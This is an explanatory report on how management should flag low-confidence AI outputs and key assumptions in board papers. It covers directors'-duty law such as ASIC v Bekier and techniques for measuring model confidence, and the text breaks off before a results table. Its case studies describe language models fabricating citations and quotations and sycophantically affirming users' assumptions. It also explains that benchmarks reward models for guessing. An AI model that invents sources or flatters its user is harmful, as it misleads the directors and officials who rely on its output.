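# How to report uncertain AI outputs and assumptions to a board of directors

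## What counts as a low-confidence AI output in a board's decision paper?

A board of directors oversees a company on behalf of its shareholders. The board appoints the chief executive, sets the company's direction and decides questions too big for management to settle alone, such as an acquisition or a new line of business. Management, meaning the chief executive and their staff, runs the company day to day. Most directors of a large listed company are outsiders with other commitments, and they meet only a few times a year.

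Directors seldom see firsthand what they are deciding about. They rely on a decision paper, in which management asks the board to approve, reject or choose something. Management picked the question, gathered the evidence and wrote the recommendation. Directors can ask questions or call for outside advice, but only after noticing that something in the paper needs asking about, and the volume of reading makes that harder. *AI in the Boardroom* (2026), a bulletin from the Canadian law firm Fasken, reports that some directors of a casino company pleaded "information overload" in *ASIC v Bekier*, an Australian case of March 2026. In Nasdaq's *Global Governance Pulse* (2026), only 22% of the 701 directors, executives and governance staff surveyed said that their board's materials needed no improvement.

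AI deepens the dependence because some of a paper's content may now come from a system whose mistakes neither the writers nor the readers can easily spot. Many boards are poorly equipped to spot them. Marks, Abrash and Probst (2025), in *Governance of AI*, reported that 66% of respondents thought their boards did not know enough about AI. Deloitte's *Progress on AI in the boardroom but room to accelerate* describes the sample as 700 directors and executives in 56 countries.

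### Three ways AI enters a paper

Suppose an insurer's board must decide whether to start selling home insurance in a coastal region where the company has never done business, and the plan includes an AI system to sort incoming claims. AI can enter the decision paper in three ways.

An analyst may have used a language model to research the region and draft the background section. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, produce text by repeatedly predicting what plausibly comes next. Plausible text is often true, but this process doesn't guarantee it. The draft can contain a source that does not exist, a real source with an invented quotation, a figure from the wrong year, or a summary that leaves out the most important paragraph. Fasken also identifies sycophancy, the tendency of some tools to affirm whatever the user already assumes, as a problem. This is a concern when the user wants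 the proposal approved.

The forecast of claims costs probably comes from a different kind of AI, a predictive model, which estimates a number from patterns in past data. It doesn't invent sources, but its errors are harder to notice. The future may differ from the past, there may be few records for some kinds of house, or somebody may have entered last year's building costs. If the paper gives only a single figure, say £41 million a year, the reader cannot see how wide a range the data would support.

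The claims-sorting system has produced nothing yet, so for this part of the paper the board relies on predictions that the system will sort 94% of claims correctly, that staff will catch the rest, and that the company will save a certain number of hours. The 94% may be the supplier's own figure, or the result of a test on tidy claims from another country. The supplier may also change the underlying model after the contract starts. Unlike a mistake in a drafted paragraph, which misleads one board once, a mistake about a deployed system can repeat with every customer until somebody notices.

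The routes can overlap. A language model may well have written the sentence that describes the forecast, and dropped its caveats along the way.

### Low-confidence outputs, weak areas and key assumptions

A *low-confidence output* is an AI answer, estimate or claim that the available evidence gives a substantial chance of being wrong. In the insurer's paper, it might be a drafted sentence about a new capital requirement that cites a regulator's document nobody can find. The definition turns on the evidence and not on the tone, so a fluent, assured sentence can qualify. "Substantial" has no fixed percentage either. One chance in ten may be tolerable in a background sentence and far too much in the figure that decides the case. (A language model will also report a confidence of its own if someone asks for it; how far that number deserves belief is a matter for measurement.)

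A *weak area* is a type of case where a model performs clearly worse than its average. Suppose the cost forecasts are off by 6% across all houses but by 30% for houses within a kilometre of the sea. The 6% figure is accurate, but it is close to useless for a board considering a coastal expansion.

A *key assumption* is something the paper treats as true that would change the recommendation if it were false. The insurer's plan might assume that severe storms stay as frequent as they were over the past twenty years. If they become a third more frequent, the new business loses money and the board should refuse it. This assumption may come from a person who typed the storm rate into a spreadsheet, not from AI. A reviewer who checks the model's outputs one by one could easily miss it, because every output might be correct given that storm rate.

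A board's options depend on whether a doubt comes from chance or from lack of knowledge. Nobody can say exactly how many storms will hit next winter, even with a perfect record of past ones, because the number varies by chance. Statisticians call this aleatory uncertainty. The insurer also does not know how well the region's houses withstand storms, because it has never insured a house there. This is epistemic uncertainty, or lack of knowledge, and inspecting five hundred roofs would reduce it. The board can respond to either kind by holding reserves, buying reinsurance or starting smaller. When the doubt comes from lack of knowledge, it can also pay to find out more, or wait.

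The line between chance and missing knowledge can move, since better meteorology turns some of what looked like chance into something a forecaster could have known. A board deciding by a set date needs to know whether anyone could learn more before then with a reasonable amount of time and money. For a doubtful reference, the answer is nearly always yes, because a library search will usually show whether the book exists.

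The other distinction is between the probability of an outcome and the strength of the evidence for that probability. Suppose the paper gives a 70% chance that the claims system goes live on time. If that figure is based on 7 of the last 10 comparable projects going live on time, a standard 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from about 40% to 89%. If it is based on 700 of 1,000 projects, the interval runs from about 67% to 73%. Three more late projects would lower the first estimate to 54% but leave the second at about 70%. The strength of the evidence also depends on how relevant the past projects are, which the interval doesn't measure. A thousand projects at software firms may be a poor guide to a project at an insurer.

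A low probability doesn't make an output low-confidence. A 50% estimate based on good data may be more dependable than a 95% estimate that a language model produced without any data.

### The Deloitte Australia report

The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) is a real counterpart to the insurer's missing document. The consulting firm Deloitte wrote it for the Australian government for A$440,000. It covers the computer system that applies automated penalties to welfare recipients. The department was in roughly the same position as a board because it had to rely on a long document that other people had written.

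Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, found up to 20 errors in Deloitte's report for the Australian government, according to Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*. The report credited a law professor at his university with a book she had never written, and it contained an invented quotation from a federal judgment. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations found that in three places the citation for one court case led to an unrelated migration case. None of these errors carried a warning. Rudge spotted the false book at once because he knew the professor's field, but a reader without that knowledge had little reason to question it. The original reference list had 141 entries and the corrected one has 127, according to Jacobs's *Deloitte admits AI hallucinated quotes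 in government report, offers partial refund*.

The first version did not mention AI. In October 2025, the department published a corrected version with a disclosure on page 58 that the team had used a set of tools built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to check whether the welfare system's code matched the compliance rules. It is less clear whether the same tools produced the false references. Jacobs wrote that Deloitte had admitted they did, but Castanet reported that Deloitte did not respond when asked whether AI had generated the errors.

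Deloitte refunded the last instalment of its fee, A$97,587. The Finance Department gave that figure to a Senate hearing, and it appears in the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). In a letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The department had to post another corrected version in February 2026.

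It is debatable how much the errors mattered. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations said publicly that the substance stood and that no recommendation had changed, but in its correspondence with Deloitte it had warned that the errors "risk undermining the substance and credibility of the analysis and recommendations". Rudge thought the recommendations could no longer be trusted. If they do hold without those references, they must have rested on something else, and a reader would want to know what it was.

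A second Deloitte report suggests that disclosing AI use would not have been enough. The report, which examined a possible merger of three universities for the government of Western Australia, disclosed the use of generative AI to gather research, summarise information and proofread. It still contained hallucinated (fabricated) references, according to UA.News' *Western Australia seeks compensation from Deloitte over errors*, which relays a Guardian investigation. It also gave the total of $514 million and $145 million in costs as $399 million instead of $659 million, though that may well be a human error. Either way, the disclosure described AI use in general terms and did not point the reader to any particular line.

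### How much boards and management use AI

According to Fasken's summary of a study Nasdaq published in May 2026, 10% of respondents said they were using AI in connection with board work, 46% were exploring, testing or planning it, and 40% had no current plans. The most common uses were drafting executive summaries (67%), summarising documents (65%) and developing presentations (45%), which are all tasks for a language model. The most common concern was the accuracy and reliability of AI content (79%).

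The study appears to be the joint report with the Society for Corporate Governance that Morrison (2026) describes in *AI in the Boardroom*. The Society is an American association of corporate secretaries and other governance professionals, and according to Morrison the report came out of a roundtable and a benchmarking survey. Neither Fasken nor Morrison gives the number of respondents or the wording of the questions. The 67% can hardly be a share of all respondents if only 10% use AI, so it is presumably a share of users, perhaps together with those planning to start.

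Fasken also cites the study for the figure that 8% of boards have an approved AI tool. The same figure appears in Nasdaq's *Pulse* survey of November and December 2025, where the sample and question are clear. Of its 701 respondents, 73% were board members and 76% were in the Americas. When asked whether their board used AI tools for its work, 8% said it used tools the organisation had approved, 46% said it was evaluating some, 34% said it had no plans for the next twelve months, and 12% were unsure. None of these answers covered directors who paste board papers into a personal ChatGPT account.

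Surveys that ask directors about their own AI use report much higher figures. Corporate Board Member's *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce* covers 104 directors of US public companies. In the past six months, 82% had used generative AI in their board work, up from 66% in September 2025. About 30% had used it to summarise board books or other meeting materials, and 54% said their company had no guidance on directors' use. OnBoard (2026), which sells software to boards and has an interest in the result, reported that 92% of directors had used AI over six months. The exact percentages deserve little weight because the samples are small or come from vendors. They are still consistent with the 8%, since most members of a board can use their own tools even if the board has not approved one.

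When directors privately use chatbots to summarize a decision paper, they add a step that management doesn't control. The writers may carefully mark a figure on page 14 as doubtful, but a director's chatbot summary may leave the mark out.

The people who assemble the papers often cannot tell whether this happens. For Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026), the firm and the Society for Corporate Governance surveyed corporate secretaries, in-house lawyers and similar staff at 92 public and 14 private companies in March and April 2026. Of the 73 public-company respondents, 71% did not know whether directors had used AI in meeting-related activities over the past six months. Of the 87 who described their company's position, 47% said it did not expressly support AI in board work. Only 8% of 72 said anyone was expected to review AI outputs, validate sources or check accuracy when directors use these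 tools.

There is less evidence about management's use of AI. Some participants in Deloitte's survey commented that the AI use they reported was by management, to prepare board materials, rather than by directors. In the Chartered Governance Institute UK & Ireland's *New research*, a survey of more than 600 governance professionals, 74% were concerned about the accuracy of AI-generated content in corporate reporting, but this figure does not measure actual errors. Neither Deloitte's survey nor Nasdaq's *Pulse* included a question about how many decision papers contain AI-drafted analysis.

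## What does the law expect managers to report and directors to ask?

A court would judge an AI-drafted decision paper under duties of care that long predate AI. Those duties can oblige managers to tell the board about a serious risk and directors to ask about it. *ASIC v Bekier*, the casino case in which directors pleaded information overload, tested both obligations. The case is relevant to AI, although the events did not involve it, because managers knew things that the board did not and because the judge discussed how boards should use AI.

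### What Star's executives did not tell the board

Star Entertainment Group operates casinos in Sydney and Queensland. Some of its business came through junkets, operators that bring wealthy gamblers to a casino. The largest, Suncity, had its own gaming room, Salon 95. Star's turnover from Suncity rose from about A$2.1 billion in the 2017 financial year to A$5.9 billion in 2019, according to *26-040MR Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties*, published by the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the country's company regulator.

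A second problem was that customers used China UnionPay cards to get money for gambling, which the card network prohibited. Star disguised the transactions as hotel and entertainment expenses and gave its bank misleading answers about them.

In December 2022, ASIC sued eleven of Star's current and former directors and executives. Under section 180(1) of Australia's Corporations Act, directors and officers must use the care and diligence of a reasonable person in their position. In March 2026, Justice Michael Lee of the Federal Court found that two of the eleven had breached this duty: Matthias Bekier, the chief executive, and Paula Martin, the general counsel (the company's most senior lawyer).

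Bekier failed to deal properly with a report from the accounting firm KPMG that identified deficiencies in Star's handling of money-laundering risk. He also failed to manage the risks in Salon 95, even after media allegations about Suncity. He did not manage the card problem properly or escalate it to the board. ASIC lost some of its claims against him, including one over the extra credit he had approved for two junkets. Martin failed to inform and advise the board properly about Suncity. She was also involved in misleading the bank and did not tell the board about that.

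Lee (2026) wrote in *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Penalty Judgment)* that Bekier, Star's chief executive, had to take all reasonable steps to tell the board about anything that exposed Star to legal, financial or reputational risk. A manager can fail in this duty by leaving something out at a single meeting. Gregory Hawkins, who ran the Sydney casino, settled with ASIC before the trial and agreed that he had attended to the board's business on 26 July 2018 and 15 August 2019 without passing on what he knew about the conduct of Suncity's representatives.

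Two findings would matter to managers in any industry. Martin had told only the chief executive about some of the risks, and this did not fulfil her duty, according to *Section 180 in action*, an analysis by the Australian law firm Mallesons. She was also the company secretary and reported directly to the chair, so she had to raise the risks with the chair and the board.

The other finding is that Bekier could not use the business judgment rule as a defence to the junket claims. The rule protects officers who make an informed decision in good faith, without a personal interest in it, and rationally believe that it serves the company. On his own evidence, Bekier had not considered the matter, so he had made no decision for the rule to protect. By the same logic, a manager who leaves a model's error rate out of a board paper might have a defence if they considered it and had a reason to omit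 it, but not if they never thought about it.

### Why the outside directors were not liable

ASIC's case against the seven non-executive directors failed. Non-executive directors sit on the board but do not work in management, and the law lets them rely on what management tells them without checking it. They can no longer do so once they know, or would know if they took ordinary care, a fact that should make a prudent director suspicious. Lawyers call such a fact a red flag, and it creates a duty to enquire.

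As Mallesons reads the judgment, the information that reached Star's directors was not a red flag. ASIC's framing also weakened its case. Some of its claims overstated how close Star was to losing its casino licences. Others assumed that the directors should have taken drastic action, such as ending the junket arrangements, when Lee thought a reasonable director would have done less. He also suspected hindsight bias in parts of the case.

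In the penalty judgment, Lee wrote that clearing the directors "did not involve any endorsement of the quality of the Board's governance culture". He had found little sign in the minutes that directors had pressed management for explanations. The main exception was a director who questioned how Star evaluated junkets' credit.

### The penalties and the appeals

In June 2026, Lee fined Bekier A$700,000 and banned him from managing corporations for six years. Martin received a A$400,000 fine and a seven-year ban. ASIC's *26-123MR Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified* reports that they must also pay 45% of the regulator's costs. The executives who had settled received much lighter penalties. Hawkins paid A$180,000 and accepted an 18-month ban, and Harry Theodore, the former chief financial officer, paid A$60,000 and accepted a nine-month ban. Bekier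 and Martin argued that they should receive similar penalties because the case was about negligence and neither had gained personally, but Lee put more weight on deterring other executives.

Both appealed on 14 July 2026. According to Neilson's *Top casino lawyer challenges findings on disclosure duties* (2026), Martin disputes the finding that a reasonable officer in her position had to inform the board about the money-laundering and card issues. That finding matters most for escalation, so a successful appeal could make the case much less useful as a guide for managers. According to Mondaq's *Star Ruling Highlights Corporate Governance Hazards*, Martin secured a stay of her fine on 10 August until the appeal is decided. ASIC is not appealing the dismissal of its case against the directors.

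### Oversized board packs

The directors had argued that nobody could reasonably expect them to read hundreds of pages before each meeting, especially when some critical papers arrived minutes beforehand. Lee rejected this argument because a board can control how much it receives and when. The chair has a particular responsibility to make sure that directors have enough information and enough time to discuss it.

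He also criticised the people who produce the papers. *AI and board reporting*, from the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD), quotes his complaint that what was once a modest bundle has become "an electronic publishing project". Executive summaries sit on top of other summaries, followed by detailed papers, annexures and technical appendices. Directors respond by reading what looks central, skimming the rest and assuming that somebody would have highlighted anything alarming. Lee suspected that the packs also protect their authors from criticism, because management can point to the page where it disclosed the problem if something goes wrong.

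This is a reason not to report AI uncertainty by listing every caveat about every model in an appendix. Management could then claim to have told the board everything, but the directors would probably miss the caveat that mattered, and under Lee's approach the appendix's length would not excuse them.

The rule that directors must understand their papers comes from an earlier case, *ASIC v Healey* (2011). The directors of Centro, a property group, had approved accounts that classified about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term. Management had prepared the accounts and the auditors had not caught the mistake. Justice John Middleton still found the directors in breach, because they knew or should have known about the debts and could have spotted the error by reading carefully. He held that directors must take an intelligent interest in the information they have, understand it and ask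 further questions when necessary, though he accepted that they do not need "infinite knowledge or ability".

*Healey* would not make a director responsible for every error in an AI-drafted paper. Centro's directors already had the facts that contradicted the accounts. A director of the insurer considering a coastal expansion might be in the same position if the paper gave a claims figure that contradicted last month's report. An invented citation to an obscure regulation is different because it may not contradict anything the director knows.

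### The judge's remarks on AI

Lee accepted that many directors already use AI informally to prepare for meetings, and saw nothing inherently wrong with that. He thought technology might relieve some of the information overload if boards used it in a principled and transparent way. He objected to directors privately relying on computer-generated summaries without an agreed policy. He wanted boards to adopt formal policies, and wrote that "any use of AI should be controlled and transparent". Each director still owes the duty of care personally, so a summary may help a director understand a paper but cannot replace the director's judgment.

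In *The role of AI in corporate governance*, Sharry, Hanson and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Australian firm Clayton Utz, apply this to both managers and directors. They advise management to be open about whether and how it used AI to prepare papers, and directors to be equally open about using AI to digest them. The wording that covers both groups is the firm's, though it fits Lee's phrase "any use".

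A practical reason for both managers and directors to disclose their use of AI is that either side's tool can leave out a caveat. If only managers disclose, nobody can trace a missing warning to a director's chatbot.

The court didn't need any of these remarks to decide the case. The conduct in dispute took place years before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and nobody's liability depended on whether a director had used AI. Lawyers call such comments *obiter dicta* (things said in passing). Other judges may find them persuasive but don't have to follow them. The underlying rule that directors must read and understand their papers has more authority, because it comes from *Healey* and other established law.

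Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, later endorsed the remarks in a May 2026 lecture, published as *Corporate Responsibility and Directors’ Duties in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Bell, 2026). His endorsement makes Australian courts more likely to take the same view, although a lecture has no legal force.

### When directors can rely on someone else's work

If a director's reliance on somebody else is challenged and the director meets the conditions in section 189 of the Corporations Act, a court presumes that the reliance was reasonable unless the other side proves otherwise.

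The information or advice must come from one of four sources:

- an employee whom the director reasonably believes to be reliable and competent in the matter
- a professional adviser or expert acting within what the director reasonably believes to be their competence
- another director or officer acting within their authority
- a board committee on which the director did not serve

The director must also rely on it in good faith and only after assessing it independently, taking into account what they know about the company and how complex the company is.

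An AI system fits none of the four descriptions. Bell points out that the expert must be a person and that a person must give or prepare the advice. An employee or adviser can still use AI, but the director may then need reasonable grounds to believe that this person is competent in using it. The insurer's directors, for example, might need some reason to think both that the head of pricing is a good actuary and that she knows when the forecasting model fails.

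The independent assessment is harder. Bell asks how a director could assess advice when nobody knows what data or reasoning produced it. The law doesn't require the director to rebuild the model, but a director could ask how it performed on past coastal claims, or whether a second method gave a similar answer. It is unclear how much of this a court would expect. A director who falls outside section 189 loses the presumption but is not in breach for that reason, and can still argue that the reliance was reasonable.

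Bell doubts that the business judgment rule would protect a director who simply adopts an AI recommendation, because the director must make the judgment and have some reasoning behind it. Some academics he discusses argue nearly the opposite, that directors may eventually have to consult AI to count as properly informed. Bell thinks it may go too far to expect a board to search everything AI could find, and that the board should ask whether it has enough reliable information to decide.

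A company that follows a chatbot's advice can lose in court. Krafton, a South Korean games company, bought the studio Unknown Worlds in 2021 for US$500 million, plus up to US$250 million in conditional later payments. It later fired the studio's leaders, and in March 2026 a Delaware judge ruled in *Fortis Advisors v Krafton* that the firings breached the acquisition agreement. According to QLS Proctor's *The price of 'free' legal advice* (2026), Krafton's strategy came from ChatGPT, not its lawyers. Bell cites the judgment when discussing AI's tendency to agree with its user. The ruling was about a contract, so it does not settle when a director breaches the duty of care by following a chatbot.

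### Delaware and the United Kingdom

Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, so its courts set much of the country's law on directors. The main authority on reporting to boards is *Caremark* (1996). Under that decision, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings them important information, and they must not ignore the warnings it produces.

A plaintiff has to show that directors acted in bad faith, for example by having no reporting system at all or by consciously ignoring red flags. Carelessness is not enough. In 2019, the Delaware Supreme Court allowed such a claim to proceed in a case about Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products caused a fatal listeria outbreak. The court found that the complaint supported an inference that the board had no system for monitoring food safety. Management had received positive listeria tests, but the board's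 minutes showed no discussion of them.

*Caremark* concerned directors, but in January 2023 a Delaware court held in a case about McDonald's that officers also owe a duty of oversight. Shareholders had sued David Fairhurst, the company's former global head of human resources, alleging that he ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment. The court held that officers must gather information within their area of responsibility and report red flags upwards. They may also have to report a red flag outside that area if it is serious enough. The ruling came before any trial, and the court dismissed the lawsuit in March 2023 without finding that Fairhurst had breached the duty.

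Under both *Bekier* and the McDonald's ruling, officers who know about a serious problem may have to report it to their superiors. But Bekier and Martin were liable for negligence, while an officer sued under the McDonald's ruling is liable only if they acted in bad faith. An engineer's superior who honestly underestimates a model's flaws would therefore be at much less risk of liability in Delaware, at least on this theory.

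Section 141(e) of Delaware's corporation statute broadly protects directors who rely in good faith on company records and on reports from officers, employees and board committees. It also protects directors who rely in good faith on outside experts who were chosen with reasonable care, if the directors reasonably believe the matter is within the expert's competence. As in Australia, an AI system does not clearly fit any of these categories, but a report from an officer who used AI might.

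The protection has limits. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the directors of Trans Union had approved the sale of their company for $55 a share after a 20-minute presentation by the chief executive. The finance chief had tested similar prices to see whether a buyer could finance the deal, not to estimate what the company was worth. The directors did not ask where the $55 came from, and the Delaware Supreme Court found them grossly negligent. (Delaware has since allowed companies to exempt directors from damages for carelessness.) A model's forecast can mislead a board in the same way if it estimates something slightly different from what the board paper describes.

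The American law firm Goodwin (2026) applies these duties to boards' own use of AI. It argues that directors cannot use an AI tool to become reasonably informed unless they are reasonably informed about the tool.

In the United Kingdom, section 174 of the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to use reasonable care, skill and diligence. Courts judge directors by what anyone in that role should know, and hold those with greater expertise to a higher standard, so a former data scientist might have to notice a problem with a forecast that other directors could miss. Section 173 requires directors to exercise independent judgment.

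### Is there a duty to flag model uncertainty?

The case for such a duty is fairly strong when a manager knows about a specific weakness and the decision depends on it. Suppose the insurer's head of pricing knows about the 30% error near the sea, but her paper mentions only the 6% average. The error exposes the company to financial risk, and the directors can't discover it from the paper. It would be odd if officers had to report a dangerous customer but not an error like this.

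The KPMG report was much like a validation report that finds serious faults in a forecasting model. It identified deficiencies in a process Star used to control risk, and the chief executive did not deal with the report properly. According to Mondaq, the court assessed Martin by considering how close she was to the risks, what information she had that the board lacked, her responsibility for framing those risks, and her influence over what reached the board. All four factors may well apply strongly to whoever turns model results into a board paper.

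But an ordinary forecasting error is very different from what happened in Star. Star's executives had alarming information about a major customer and about a deception of the company's bank. Lee also stressed that casinos have unusual privileges and demanding obligations. Mondaq argues that his principles apply equally to banks and insurers, but that is commentary on the ruling, and they would apply less directly to an unregulated manufacturer.

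Section 180(1) also requires officers to respond to foreseeable risks only as far as is reasonable, given the costs and benefits. Every model has some error, and a duty to report all of it would produce the bloated packs that Lee criticised. The cases support a duty to report a doubt that points to possible serious harm to the company or could change a major decision, but they give little support to a duty to attach a confidence figure to every AI output.

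The outcome is harder to predict if nobody tested the model. Most of the findings in *Bekier* concerned what executives knew and failed to act on or report. If the head of pricing never checked the coastal forecasts, she can report only that she didn't check. A court might still find that a reasonable officer would have checked before recommending a coastal expansion, but that is a claim about careful preparation and would need its own evidence. It would be a bad result if managers could avoid the duty by not checking.

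It is hard to say whether the use of AI is itself a red flag for directors. Bell suggests that a director would have to justify trusting a delegate who relied on AI, because AI is known to hallucinate and to sound confident. If courts agree, the line "AI helped prepare this paper" might be enough to require directors to ask questions. That would become unworkable once nearly every paper carried the same line. A specific warning is a much better candidate for a red flag. Directors who are told that the forecasts are unreliable near the sea know a fact that undermines their reliance, and they would be unwise to approve the expansion without asking about it.

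So a clear warning protects the manager and puts more responsibility on the board. Managers may be tempted to warn too much, and some directors may prefer not to be warned.

Bell proposes a policy that would partly address this. Management would tell the board whether it had used AI in reports, advice or recommendations, how it obtained and verified the information, and whether it considered the information reliable and accurate. The statement about reliability and accuracy goes beyond the general disclosure in Deloitte's Western Australian report, which did not help readers find the report's errors. Bell presents the policy as prudent rather than as a current legal requirement.

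No court appears to have held an officer liable for failing to tell a board how uncertain an AI output was. It is also unsettled whether AI-generated advice can qualify for protection under section 189 or section 141(e), and how much checking a director must do once a paper discloses that AI helped write it. Martin's appeal could clarify when an officer has to take a known risk to the board, but it won't answer those questions.

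## Can an AI system tell when its own answer is unreliable?

The insurer's head of pricing can warn the board about the coastal forecasts only if she knows they are worse. For most of the sentences and figures in an AI-assisted paper, nobody knows how reliable they are. If the AI system gave a confidence figure that was low for its wrong answers and high for its right ones, staff could save a lot of work by concentrating their checks on the answers with low figures.

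Several methods produce a confidence figure for an AI system's answer, and in recent tests the better ones distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than chance. They still miss errors that a board would care about. Most cannot catch a wrong answer that the model gives every time it is asked.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose a language model answers 200 questions about the coastal region and attaches a confidence percentage to each answer. It marks half of the answers 90%, and 70 of those 100 are right. It marks the other half 60%, and 55 of those 100 are right.

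*Calibration* is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove right. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). An analyst groups the answers by confidence, finds the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

n_b is the number of answers in group b, and N is the total number of answers. The example gives 0.5 × |0.70 − 0.90| + 0.5 × |0.55 − 0.60| = 0.125, so the model's confidence differs from its accuracy by 12.5 percentage points on average.

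*Discrimination* is how well a confidence signal separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A coin toss scores 0.5 and a perfect signal scores 1. The model in the example scores only 0.58. An analyst who checked only the answers with 60% confidence would miss 30 of the 75 errors.

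A model can do well on discrimination and badly on calibration, or the reverse. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) describes a system that gives 100% confidence to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. Its discrimination is perfect, but anyone who took the 99% literally would be badly misled. A model that gave 62.5% to all 200 answers in the example would have no calibration error, but nobody could use its scores to decide which answers to check.

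Poor calibration is easier to repair than poor discrimination. If tests show that answers given with 90% confidence are right 70% of the time, the company can read 90% as 70%, provided the new questions resemble the tested ones. Relabelling the confidence scores leaves their order unchanged, so it does not improve discrimination.

### Token probabilities and stated confidence

A language model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words, by calculating a probability for every possible next token. Software can combine the probabilities of the tokens in an answer into one score, usually adjusting for length so that long answers don't score badly just for being long.

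This method treats improbable wording as a sign of a doubtful fact, but wording can also be improbable because the model has spread its probability over several ways of saying the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, give the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris", which a simple score treats as three different answers. One way to avoid this problem is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read off the probability of the token "True".

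Both versions need a supplier that gives customers the probabilities, which an ordinary chat window doesn't show. Farquhar and colleagues could not get them for GPT-4 during their experiments, though OpenAI later made them available. Training can also make the probabilities less trustworthy. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), training on human feedback made GPT-4's answer probabilities less well calibrated, possibly because such training favours confident responses.

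Stated confidence is much easier to get, because an analyst can ask any chatbot how sure it is on a scale from 0 to 100. Relying on that number assumes it tracks accuracy, even though the model generates it as text, like the rest of the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* warns that stated confidence and token probabilities don't measure the same thing, and reports that models are mostly overconfident when asked for a number.

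### Repeated answers and semantic entropy

An analyst can also ask any chatbot the same question several times, each time in a new conversation, and see whether the answers agree. This method assumes that the model's wrong answers vary while its right ones stay the same. It also requires the model to choose its words partly at random, as most do by default, because without that randomness the answers will be nearly identical whether they are right or wrong.

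Semantic entropy turns this check into a number. Farquhar and colleagues had the model answer each question ten times. Software then put two answers in the same group if each implied the other, and measured how widely the answers were spread across the groups. In the simplest version, p_k is the share of answers in group k:

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k

Suppose the analyst asks how much capital a new home insurer needs in the coastal region. If all ten answers give the same amount in different words, the entropy is 0. If five answers give one amount, three give another and two give a third, it is about 1.03. If all ten amounts differ, it is 2.30. This version needs only the answers and a second program to compare their meanings, not token probabilities.

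Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and tasks. Its average AUROC was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy measure that ignored meaning and 0.698 for the true-or-false method. The models were Llama 2, Falcon and an early Mistral, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the method does not depend on those models. The grouping step can make mistakes. In one case, the software treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and flagged a correct date as doubtful.

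### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction suits the insurer's claims forecast better because it produces a range that contains the true figure at a guaranteed rate. It needs past cases that have known outcomes and were not used to train the forecasting model. Suppose the insurer has 99 of them. An analyst records how far each forecast missed, sorts the misses from smallest to largest, and takes the 90th. If that miss was £6 million, the forecast of £41 million becomes a 90% range of £35 million to £47 million. In general, with n past cases and a tolerated failure rate of α, the analyst takes the miss in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

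If the new case comes from the same process as the old ones, its miss is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 possible places in the ordering, so it has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest past miss. This holds even for a bad model, though its range will be wider. The analyst doesn't need to see inside the model, but does need at least nine past cases to get a finite 90% range.

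The guarantee depends on the new case resembling the old ones. If all 99 old cases came from inland regions, it does not apply to coastal ones. The guarantee is also an average. If one case in ten is coastal, a range that succeeds 95% of the time inland and 45% of the time on the coast still succeeds 90% of the time overall.

The same approach works for the system that sorts claims, except that it gives a set of categories rather than a range. The set might be "storm damage" alone or "storm damage or flood", and staff can look at any claim with more than one category. Open-ended text is harder, because nobody can list all the possible answers in advance.

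### Why language models guess

Models often give unreliable answers when they could write "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. The four researchers, three of whom worked at OpenAI, asked a DeepSeek model to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew the date. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, none in the right season.

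Kalai and colleagues first consider pretraining, when a model learns to predict text from a huge collection of documents. A model that reliably generated true statements could also sort true statements from false ones, so generating them is at least as hard as sorting them. They prove that, leaving aside some correction terms, a pretrained model's error rate when generating statements is at least twice its error rate when sorting valid statements from invalid ones.

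True answers are hard to tell from false ones when the facts follow no pattern. For example, nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays. Under simplified assumptions, the share of such facts that a pretrained model gets wrong is at least the share that appeared exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays appeared exactly once, the model would be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. It will rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear often in the data. A minor rule on coastal insurance probably appears rarely, so the model is more likely to get it wrong.

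Developers then train the model further, partly to reduce such errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests hinder this by rewarding guesses. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that doesn't.

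They propose telling the model the penalty for a mistake. The instructions would be to answer only if it is more than t confident, with one point for a right answer, none for "I don't know" and a loss of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If p is the chance of being right, the average score for answering is p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t), which is positive only when p is greater than t. A wrong answer loses three points at a threshold of 75% and nine at 90%.

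Vempala, a co-author, called the work "entirely theoretical" in a talk about the paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The later version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), added an experiment with four leading models of the time. Each model answered 4,326 factual questions. In a second condition, it answered every question twice and declined to answer if it judged that its two responses disagreed. The table gives the results as shares of all questions, calculated from the published scores.

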